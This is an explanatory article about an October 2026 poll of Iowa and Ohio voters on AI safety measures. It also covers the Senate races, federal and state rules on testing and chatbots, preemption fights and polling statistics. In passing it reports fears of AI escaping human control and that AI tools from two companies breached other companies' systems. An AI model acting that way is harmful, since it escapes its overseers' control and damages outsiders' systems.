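# The October 2026 poll of Iowa and Ohio voters on AI safety measures

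## What was the poll, and what was at stake in Iowa and Ohio?

From 19 to 22 October 2026, Inquire, a Republican polling firm run by Rob Schmidt, asked 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio about ten proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safer. At least 73% of respondents in each state supported every proposal. The proposals included keeping the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands, stronger parental controls, government safety tests before a company releases a model, and a rule that chatbots must tell people they are AI. Both states voted on 3 November in the midterms, the congressional elections halfway through a president's term, and Republicans lost the US Senate seat they were defending in each state.

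Inquire reported its results in a polling memo with a file name dated 27 October. Ashley Gold of the news site Semafor first reported the poll on 29 October. The technology news site The Next Web published Stanciuc (2026), *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, a day later, and the poll's figures here come from Stanciuc's account of the memo. Inquire did not say in the memo who paid for the poll.

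In American usage, a Republican pollster works mainly for Republican candidates and causes, but Inquire's respondents came from both parties. The firm's politics give the result some extra interest, because a Republican firm has less reason than a group campaigning for AI regulation to look for voters who want more rules. But this is weak reassurance while nobody outside knows who the client is, because such a group can also hire a Republican firm.

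Inquire also wrote, "Candidates who champion common-sense safety measures stand to benefit," and warned that opponents of such measures risked a backlash. This advice came a week before polling day, which was late for a Senate campaign, but it may have been more useful to people thinking about the next Congress.

### Two seats the Republicans were defending

The Senate has 100 members, who serve six-year terms, and about a third of the seats come up for election every two years. Republicans went into the 2026 elections with 53 seats to the Democrats' 47. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to win control, because Vice President JD Vance could break a 50–50 tie for the Republicans, as Stevenson explained in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances* (2026). Iowa and Ohio could supply two of those four seats.

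Iowa's Senate seat was open because Joni Ernst, the Republican who held it, had decided not to seek a third term. The Republican Ashley Hinson, a member of the US House, ran against the Democrat Josh Turek, a state legislator (Skinner and Commander, 2026, *Josh Turek defeats Ashley Hinson in Iowa Senate race*). Few Iowans had known much about Turek before the campaign. Krebs (2026), in *Democrat Josh Turek wins the Senate seat in Iowa*, reported that he had won two Paralympic gold medals in wheelchair basketball, represented Council Bluffs in the legislature, and called himself a "prairie populist". Krebs also reported that he campaigned hard on health care and on Hinson's support for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Donald Trump's tax and spending law.

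Most strategists already rated Iowa's Senate race a toss-up in September, according to Everett (2026), in *Democratic Turek holds narrow lead in Iowa Senate race, internal polling shows*. The state's recent record should have made the seat safe for Hinson. Trump won Iowa by more than 13 points in 2024, according to a statement by David Paleologos, director of Suffolk University's polling centre, quoted by News From The States. Republicans also held every Iowa seat in Congress, the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature.

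The race stayed close. Suffolk had Turek ahead by 48% to 44% at the start of October. A larger YouGov poll, which Skinner covered in *Josh Turek is winning over Iowa Trump voters* (2026), put Turek at 47% and Hinson at 46% among 2,245 likely voters between 6 and 12 October. Skinner read that poll as a sign that some Trump voters had crossed over to Turek, since 52% of the sample had voted for Trump in 2024 and only 41% for Kamala Harris. The headline numbers don't quite prove this, because Harris voters and people who had voted for neither could together just account for Turek's 47%. But they do show that Hinson was missing some of Trump's voters, whether they had moved to Turek, moved to a minor candidate or were still undecided.

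Ohio's election was a special election to fill the rest of the Senate term that Vance had won in 2022 and left to become vice president. In January 2025 Governor Mike DeWine appointed Jon Husted, a fellow Republican and Ohio's lieutenant governor, to replace him, and in November 2026 voters had to choose who would serve until January 2029. Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, had represented Ohio in the Senate for three terms before losing the state's other seat in 2024 to the Republican Bernie Moreno, by 50.1% to 46.5%. Trump carried Ohio by 11.2 points that year, so Brown lost by much less than the Democratic presidential ticket did.

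Both parties spent accordingly, and advertising in the Ohio race eventually passed $500 million, according to a *Columbus Dispatch* figure that Stevenson repeated. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor was the fall in Trump's popularity, and that economic worries had made the state competitive again. In Iowa, the candidates' first debate focused on tariffs, immigration and voting records. They also fought over the state's economy while voters worried about inflation and fuel prices. None of these issues was about AI, but when two candidates are a point or two apart, an issue that sways only a few voters can matter, and a pollster could plausibly tell either side that AI might be such an issue.

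### How AI became a campaign subject

Jobs were the most obvious reason for concern about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published at the end of March, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about this. Opinion of AI was getting worse even as more people used it. Just before the midterms, the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, said it was writing its own AI bill, as Stanciuc reported alongside the Inquire results.

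Children's safety was another concern. Chatbots now act as tutors, confidants and even romantic partners, and parents often cannot see what bots and teenagers say to each other. In 2025 the pollster Kristen Soltis Anderson found that voters worried about what AI-generated content could do to children and teenagers, in a survey behind Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. The ban would have stopped states from regulating AI, and Anderson reported that voters did not want the federal government telling their states what they could do about the problem. Inquire's own list of ten measures included parental controls and a ban on chatbot relationships with minors.

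Data centres also made AI a local issue. AI models run in these warehouses full of computers, which consume a great deal of electricity, and opponents blame them for rising household bills. Voters who have never thought about how a company tests its models may still have views about a data centre proposed on the edge of town. In an October poll that Embold Research ran for Heatmap Pro, 71% of respondents said they would oppose a data centre near their home, according to Stanciuc.

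Fear of the most powerful models is harder to interpret, because people don't seem to act on it. They worry that such systems could help someone build weapons or escape human control. In a national survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Direct questions about government action got a much stronger response. In a Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). Nearly all polling on AI shows this gap, because people who call an issue urgent when a pollster raises it do not necessarily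 bring it up themselves.

Others had polled Iowa and Ohio on the subject before Inquire did. In February the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive elections, including Iowa and Ohio, for *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026). Two Ohio State University professors then surveyed 501 Ohio adults. King and Gavazzi (2026), in *Ohioans don't want AI to control us*, concluded that Ohioans across party lines wanted to use AI productively, regulate it and keep humans in charge. By the autumn, similar findings were appearing every couple of weeks. In mid-September Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that half the voters in a new poll thought AI was moving too fast. On 1 October Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported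 that a large majority in another survey wanted AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks.

Still, the two Senate races were mostly about other issues. In the second half of August, the Democratic-leaning project Navigator Research commissioned a survey of 600 likely voters in each of four states: Alaska, Iowa, Ohio and Texas. Voters picked the five issues that Congress should put first. In Navigator Research's *Expanding the Battleground* (2026), 48% chose inflation and the cost of living and 47% chose government corruption, followed by jobs, health care and government spending. AI was not in the top five.

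### Likely voters, margins of error and memos

Inquire polled likely voters in Iowa and Ohio rather than all adults. Many adults skip midterm elections, so a survey of all adults, like the one from Ohio State, includes many people who won't vote. A likely voter is a respondent whom the pollster judges probable to vote, based on stated intention, voting record or both. This judgement is partly guesswork, and pollsters make it differently. Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo (2026), in *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters*, used three questions: how closely people followed news about the candidates, how often they voted in midterms, and how likely they were to vote this time. They then gave slightly more weight to respondents who seemed likely to vote. Another firm might drop everyone who seems unlikely to vote, so two pollsters could get somewhat different results from the same interviews.

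Inquire gave a margin of error of 4.4 points in each state. This means that in 95 of 100 random samples, the poll figure would fall within 4.4 points of the true value. If half of Inquire's Iowa sample says yes to a question, the share among all likely voters in Iowa is probably between 45.6% and 54.4%. The margin depends mainly on how many people the pollster reaches, so a sample of about 500 is just as precise in Ohio as in Iowa, even though Ohio has more than three times as many people.

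Skinner gave the margin of error for the YouGov poll of the Iowa race as 3.1 points. Turek's 47% could therefore have meant true support of anywhere from about 44% to 50%, and Hinson's 46% anywhere from about 43% to 49%, so the one-point lead is very weak evidence of who was ahead. Support of 73%, by contrast, is so far above half that sampling error is very unlikely to have made a minority look like a majority.

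Polls can also be wrong for reasons other than chance. The methodology note to Wave Polling and Research's *August 7–11, 2026 Poll of U.S. Registered Voters* (2026) lists several: the people who answer may differ from those who refuse, the pollster may be unable to reach some voters, and respondents may report their own views or behaviour inaccurately. A margin of error covers none of these, so the true uncertainty is always larger than the published number.

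The memo should be read with some caution, because a polling memo is a pollster's short summary of selected results, often written to persuade, and not the full questionnaire and tables. In February the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans, circulated such a memo on Turek's Democratic primary in Iowa, although it had no candidate in that contest. The NRSC's *Iowa Democrat Senate Primary* (2026) put the state senator Zach Wahls at 30% and Turek at 23%, with 42% undecided, and argued that Wahls could extend his lead. The Cedar Rapids Gazette's *Campaign Almanac* (2026) reported that the poll appeared designed to boost a candidate whom Republicans considered weaker. Turek won the nomination in June.

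The numbers in that memo may have been accurate. But the committee chose which ones to release, when to release them and how to interpret them, and a reader without the full results has no good way to check that interpretation. Bleeding Heartland's *Polls test impact of superintendent's arrest on Iowa Senate race* made the same complaint about an earlier NRSC poll of the primary, for which the committee had not published the complete results, the questionnaire or the test it used to decide who counted as a Democratic primary voter. Nothing suggests that Inquire was being similarly selective with its AI poll. But its memo is the same kind of document and also offers candidates a lesson, so its percentages need to be read alongside the questions that produced them.

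## What would the measures require, and which are already law?

Stanciuc named six of Inquire's ten measures: one on keeping dangerous AI from enemies, one on government testing, and four on chatbots and children, including a ban on self-harm instructions. Federal export controls already cover part of the first. No federal law requires companies to submit their models for government testing. Most of the binding rules on chatbots are state laws, and California and New York have gone much further than Iowa and Ohio.

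### Keeping dangerous AI from enemies

A law with this aim can control the chips that AI runs on or the models themselves. Chips are easier to control because a powerful model needs thousands of them and only a few companies make the best ones. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required exporters to get a licence before shipping the most advanced AI chips to China. An exporter has to work out whether a chip is powerful enough to be covered, find out who will use it, and apply. Wilful violators can face up to 20 years in prison. The rules apply to companies in Iowa and Ohio, and neither state could write its own version because foreign trade is a federal matter.

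The main dispute is over how strict the licensing should be. In January 2026 the department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, after previously blocking them. Supporters of such sales argue that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and stop depending on American technology. Opponents answer that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. Inquire found 94% support in Iowa and 93% in Ohio for keeping the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands, but both sides of this dispute say they want that, so a senator can't tell from the poll how to vote on a chip sale.

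Models are harder to control, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it without its maker's permission. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. That left the protection of weights largely to the companies, which have commercial reasons to guard them but may not spend enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. California's 2025 law on advanced models adds a little pressure by requiring the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. None of this helps with open-weight models, which developers put online for anyone to download. To write a serious law, legislators would have to decide whether some models are too dangerous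 to publish that way, and American companies disagree about this.

### Testing before release

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or faults before its release. Testers might see whether the model can break into a computer network or give real help to someone making a pathogen, and whether users can get around its safeguards. The federal government's main testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models that companies agree to share.

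In May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order that would go further. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked for the order to include mandatory tests for cyberattack and weapons risks, a rule that companies must pass security reviews to win federal contracts, and a permanent enforcement body in the Commerce Department.

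The resulting policy was much weaker. Trump gave his officials their instructions in June, and on 3 August a White House official said the details of the tests were final. The tests measure how well the most advanced models can hack, and companies take part voluntarily (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

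A decent argument for keeping the test questions secret is that a company that knew them could train its model to pass. The case for not telling the public what counts as failing, or who sees the results, seems much weaker. The Federation of American Scientists made a related complaint in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), its proposal for strengthening Trump's Executive Order 14409. It argued that Americans should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

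California and New York have binding laws that mainly require disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a very large model must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

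New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before she signed. Neither Iowa nor Ohio appears to have a comparable law, though people there use the same models as Californians and so get some of the benefit.

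Suppose a company has finished a new model, and in tests it breaks into a typical corporate network in one attempt out of ten. In Inquire's poll, 85% of Iowa voters and 87% of Ohio voters supported government safety testing before release, but those voters could have had very different views on whether such a model is safe enough to release.

Under the White House scheme, the government learns about the problem only if the company volunteers for the tests, and the company does not have to wait before releasing the model. In California, the company judges the result against its own published plan and can release the model if it has followed the plan and made the required disclosures. If Congress adopted the proposals from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the test would be compulsory and the company could lose federal contracts over a bad result, but Congress would still have to decide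 whether the enforcement body could stop the release. New York's original bill would have prohibited the company from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable, and a court might have had to decide whether one in ten was unreasonable.

These arrangements differ in who makes the decision and in what happens when the tester is wrong. A government that can block a release may hold back a useful and harmless model for months, while one that can only publish a report may be unable to stop the release of a dangerous model. The tests are also still fairly crude. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argued that advanced AI was exposing the limits of current testing systems. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, but if they don't find one, they may just not have tried hard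 enough. A law that required proof of safety would therefore probably block every model, and a law that only required testers to find nothing dangerous would reward careless testing.

### Rules for chatbots

A disclosure rule is the simplest chatbot measure. It would require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and a regulator could check compliance by opening the app. Since 2019, California has banned bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Governor Newsom signed the state's companion chatbot law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It also requires companies to tell users that a companion bot is AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Federal law has no equivalent general rule, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers.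 People mostly argue about how often the notice should appear and whether it does much good for lonely users who already know that the companion is software.

California's companion law covers self-harm too. An operator must have a procedure to keep its bot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law lets teenagers use companion bots, but an operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on the attorney general.

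In June 2026, New York's legislature gave final passage to S 9051, which would ban companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and fine them up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The vote was unanimous, but the bill still needed Governor Hochul's signature to become law. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as filling a gap that Congress had left.

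Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. In its original form, the bill would make chatbot companies verify users' ages, ban AI companions for minors, and require bots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose bots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act, which Senator Husted of Ohio introduced in September 2025, relies more on parents. A minor would need a parent's consent to use a companion bot, and the company would have to alert the parent if the child expressed suicidal thoughts.

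Husted kept working on the subject through the campaign. In June 2026 he joined a bipartisan bill to penalise the makers of chatbots that simulate children in sexually explicit conversations (Gray, 2026, *Husted Joins Bipartisan Bill Targeting Sexually Explicit AI Chatbots That Simulate Children*). At the end of July he and the Democrat Andy Kim introduced another, which would require parental safeguards and prohibit bots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children. Its provisions nearly match three of Inquire's measures (News 12, 2026, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*). The Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Adam Schiff also proposed the SAFE KIDS Act (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*).

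Agreement between the parties did not produce a law quickly. The House approved a package of child safety measures by a wide margin on 29 June, but the package differed from Senate versions of some of the measures (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some of them dealing with chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Husted's bills will need a new sponsor.

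For now, the main federal rule on parental consent is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. It requires online services aimed at children to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from a child under 13, but it doesn't require permission for children 13 or older.

Iowa and Ohio have some laws that touch on AI and children, but they mostly address other problems. In 2024, Iowa extended its criminal law to computer-altered sexual images of identifiable minors. Ohio required school districts to adopt policies on AI use by July 2026. The attorneys general of both states can also sue companies that deceive consumers, under general laws that predate chatbots. Those laws might cover a chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist, but they are poorly suited to one that doesn't misrepresent what it is but is bad for a 14-year-old.

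### Checking ages, and what counts as a companion

Any rule that applies only to minors requires a way to identify them. Asking for a date of birth is easy, but children can lie. Checking a government ID is more reliable, but adults must then hand over identity documents to use a chatbot, and someone has to process and perhaps store them. Software can estimate age from a face or from how a person writes, but it is least reliable around age 18, where accuracy matters most, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old look and write alike. A company can set the cut-off high enough to catch nearly every minor, but it will then also block many young adults, who will have to show ID.

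People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, so linking a chat log to a verified identity is unusually sensitive. This is why privacy groups often oppose child safety bills whose aims they share. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) opposed one federal bill mainly for the reason given in his title, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Parents differ over how much a teenager should be able to do unsupervised, and a compulsory setting takes that choice away from some of them. Alerts to parents raise a similar problem, since they could save one child's life but stop another child from asking for help.

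The free speech question is unsettled. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages, which helps legislators who want age checks. But chatbots mostly produce lawful speech that isn't pornography, and in 2011 the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In April 2025 a federal judge struck down Ohio's law requiring parental consent for children under 16 to use social media, and the state appealed. A chatbot company could challenge age checks on much the same grounds, though it would first have to persuade a court that a machine's output deserves protection as speech. A federal judge in a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to accept that claim in May 2025, at an early stage of the case.

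Legislators also have to define a companion. A narrow definition covers apps that sell a virtual girlfriend but misses a general assistant that a lonely teenager uses in the same way, so a "ban on chatbot relationships with minors" could leave out the chatbots most minors use. A broad definition could catch homework helpers and characters in video games. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to get state rules written to exempt some of their key products. It also described the case of Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter Juliana started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

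### Who gets to make the rules

Preemption is a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Congress has not done this for AI. The ban on state AI rules that Common Sense Media polled about in 2025 failed that July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's tax and spending bill.

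Trump then tried to get some of the same effect without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws they considered onerous. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. Inquire's measures for children are therefore less at risk from this effort than its testing measure.

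An order like this can threaten states with lawsuits and, where Congress has allowed it, conditions on grants, but it can't repeal their laws. A federal agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed every federal preemption move since then, makes roughly this argument in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Courts will have to settle the details, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treated a court fight over Colorado as the test case.

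Congress could end the argument with a statute. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also put existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley noted in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

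Under this draft, companies would accept regular federal audits, which they do not face now, and states would lose the power to require more for three years. Whether that is a good trade depends on how strong the audits are. Auditing every six months would not ensure that each model is tested before release, since a company could release a model in February and have its next audit in June.

The midterms have probably made a deal on the industry's terms less likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes.

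### The case against the rules

AI companies and their backers put hundreds of millions of dollars into the midterms, and their main demand was a single national framework. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that 50 different state regimes would slow development and give China an edge. The concern has some merit. A chatbot company that must give notice every 30 minutes in one state and every three hours in another, with a different definition of "companion" in each, will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety. A large company can afford this, but a start-up might block users in the states with awkward rules.

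In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills. She argued that many copied ineffective ideas from social media laws, including age verification and blanket bans, but she supported parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards against documented harms. On the chatbot measures, then, the critics and the voters in Inquire's poll disagree less than the campaign spending would suggest, and mostly about bans.

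Congress could fix the fragmentation by passing a decent national standard. The industry's opponents object to preempting state laws with a weak standard or none in place. The laws on advanced models are also less fragmented than one would expect from the figure of 50. New York largely followed California, and the heaviest duties fall on a few very rich companies.

The argument that regulation would help China catch up is strongest against tests that could delay a release, because a few months can matter when rival models are close. Even there it is weakened by the fact that the Chinese government itself requires security assessments for many public chatbots. The argument has almost no force against parental controls or a notice that a chatbot is AI, because these wouldn't make the US lose its lead. Opponents of regulation would make a better case if they said which rules would reduce that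 lead, and by how much, and conceded the rest.

Cost and delay are serious objections to mandatory testing in particular. The government would need many skilled testers, whom AI companies pay far more than it does, and a short-staffed agency with the power to block releases would delay them. One answer is to test only the few most powerful models and set a deadline after which a company may release its model. That would limit the delay, but some models would be released before the agency had finished testing them.

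### The AFL-CIO's own bill

Writing its own bill was a natural next step for the AFL-CIO, whose president, Liz Shuler, had complained for months before the announcement that politicians were not doing the job. "We have so much potential with legislation, but no one has the will," she said at one event (National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*). In June she spoke of a "dearth of leadership" among elected officials (Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026).

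"Data centers will be built," Shuler said in the October announcement, as Stanciuc reported. A bill that tried to stop construction would split her federation of 65 unions, because for some of them AI is the best source of work in years. Data centers accounted for all the growth in private nonresidential construction spending in July, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*. Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that unions of electricians and plumbers have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on building them.

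The AFL-CIO's past demands are the best guide to the bill's likely contents. In its 2025 statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence*, it called for workers to have a say in how companies develop and introduce AI, for bargaining over its use, and for enforcement strong enough to deter employers. According to Bomey, it has also pressed state legislatures to stop AI from surveilling workers and from making health care decisions without human oversight. Its technology institute is working with a think tank on a series about federal policy. One brief covered unemployment insurance, and another, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, covered bargaining power.

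No text of the bill seems to have appeared by early December. If the bill follows these earlier demands, it will overlap very little with the six measures Stanciuc named. None of those six would stop an employer from replacing workers with software or using software to monitor them. Voters in Iowa and Ohio may well support rules against these practices too, but Inquire's results on chatbots and model testing are not evidence that they do.

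## How precise are the figures, and who paid for them?

Inquire published a margin of error of 4.4 points, which is about the smallest its samples could have. The real margin is almost certainly larger, perhaps by half. That doesn't put the majority for any of the ten measures in doubt, but it makes some closer findings from the same poll shaky, including Iowa Republicans' preference for safety rules.

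### The published margin

The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far a random sample's result typically is from the true share. About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share.

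For an answer given by half of Iowa's 501 respondents, the margin of error is 4.4 points at 95% confidence. With p at 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 501 gives 0.000499, the square root of that is 0.0223, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0438. The margin for Ohio's 504 respondents is the same after rounding.

Pollsters publish the margin of error for a 50% result, where it is largest. Keeping the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands had 94% support in Iowa, with a margin of 2.1 points. The lowest support for any measure was 73%, with a margin of 3.9 points. If the sample were a simple random one, that margin would put true support between about 69% and 77%.

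### Weighting and the design effect

No political poll is a simple random sample, in which every likely voter has the same chance of selection and everyone selected answers. Samples come out unbalanced, often with too many graduates or older people, and pollsters correct this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one.

In YouGov's October tables for Iowa, *Iowa General Election 2026* (2026), for example, 35% of likely voters were under 45. Suppose another pollster interviews 500 Iowans and only 100 of them are that young. To correct the age mix, the pollster counts each younger respondent as 1.75 people and each older one as about 0.81. If those 100 younger respondents happen to be unusual, the weights magnify the error.

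The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase a poll's sampling variance over that of a simple random sample. If the weights average one, it is roughly one plus their variance, which comes to 1.14 here. The 500 interviews therefore give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 440. Pollsters normally weight on several characteristics at once, which makes the weights vary more and reduces precision further.

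The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation's *CG Questionnaire Ohio Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) allows for this by adding one to the variance of the weights, dividing by the sample size and taking the square root. For 2,000 Iowans the programme surveyed about AI in May and June, the Iowa version gives a margin of 2.9 points, compared with 2.2 from the simple formula.

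Anyone can reverse this calculation for a published poll by dividing the stated margin by the simple one and squaring the result. The table shows the results for Inquire and six other 2026 polls, including a July survey of Wisconsin voters by Marquette Law School (2026).

| Poll | Respondents | Simple margin | Stated margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquire, Iowa | 501 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
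| Suffolk, Iowa, August | 500 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, national | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.84 | 1.5 |
| Program for Public Consultation, Iowa | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Marquette Law School, Wisconsin | 838 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| AI Policy Institute, eight states | 3,969 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| YouGov, Iowa, October | 2,245 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Inquire's figure matches the simple formula to the decimal, so it appears to include no allowance for a design effect. Inquire's samples may have needed almost no weighting, but that would be unusual. Publishing the simple figure is common and not sinister, though it makes small polls look a bit more precise than they are. Suffolk did so for the August poll that News From The States covered, as did the pollster behind a March survey of 1,200 Iowans, with a margin of 2.8 points, that the Miami Herald (2026) described.

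YouGov's poll has the largest design effect in the table, so applying it to Inquire's poll is a harsh test. YouGov's stated margin is about 1.5 times the simple one, and the same factor would raise Inquire's margin from 4.4 points to about 6.6. That is plausible for a state poll. Marist stated a margin of 6.6 points for its October survey of Iowa's likely voters, according to Political Wire's *Josh Turek Leads in Iowa Senate Race* (2026).

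On this harsher assumption, each of Inquire's samples is about as precise as a random sample of 220 people. The margin of error on a 73% result becomes 5.8 points, which puts the bottom of the range at about 67%, and even the least popular measure still has clear majority support.

### Leads, and groups within the sample

A lead is less certain than either of the percentages that make it up, because a respondent who switches sides lowers one and raises the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the margin on the lead is:

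1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

Inquire asked voters which party they trusted more on AI. In Ohio, 43% picked Republicans and 39% picked Democrats. With 504 respondents, the 95% margin of error on that four-point lead is 7.9 points, so the actual gap could be anywhere from a Democratic lead of about four points to a Republican lead of about twelve. If Ohioans were evenly divided, roughly a third of random samples would show one party ahead by at least four points. Iowa split 43% to 43%, and neither state's result shows that voters trust one party more.

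The figures for general opinion of AI are also uncertain. Iowans viewed AI unfavourably by 44% to 37%, a gap of seven points with a margin of error of 7.9. Ohio's gap was eight points with a margin of 7.8, so it exceeds the margin only if weighting did not reduce the precision of Inquire's poll. Averaging the two states gives a gap of 7.5 points and a margin of 5.5, so unfavourable views probably do outnumber favourable ones across the two states. If Inquire's weighting had the same design effect as YouGov's, even that gap would fall inside the margin.

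In Iowa, 67% of voters wanted reasonable safety measures even if the US is not always first in AI, and 24% preferred innovation with fewer rules. That 43-point lead has a margin of error of 7.5 points, or about 11 with the larger design effect, so sampling error could not plausibly reverse it.

Results for one party's voters rest on far fewer interviews. Stanciuc reported that Republicans chose safety measures over fewer regulations by 50% to 39% in Iowa and by 56% to 38% in Ohio, but didn't give the number of Republicans in either sample. About 200 is a reasonable guess for Iowa, since 42% of the likely voters in *Iowa General Election 2026* were registered Republicans, and 42% of Inquire's Iowa sample would be 210 people. The same guess is rougher for Ohio, where voters don't register with a party in the same way.

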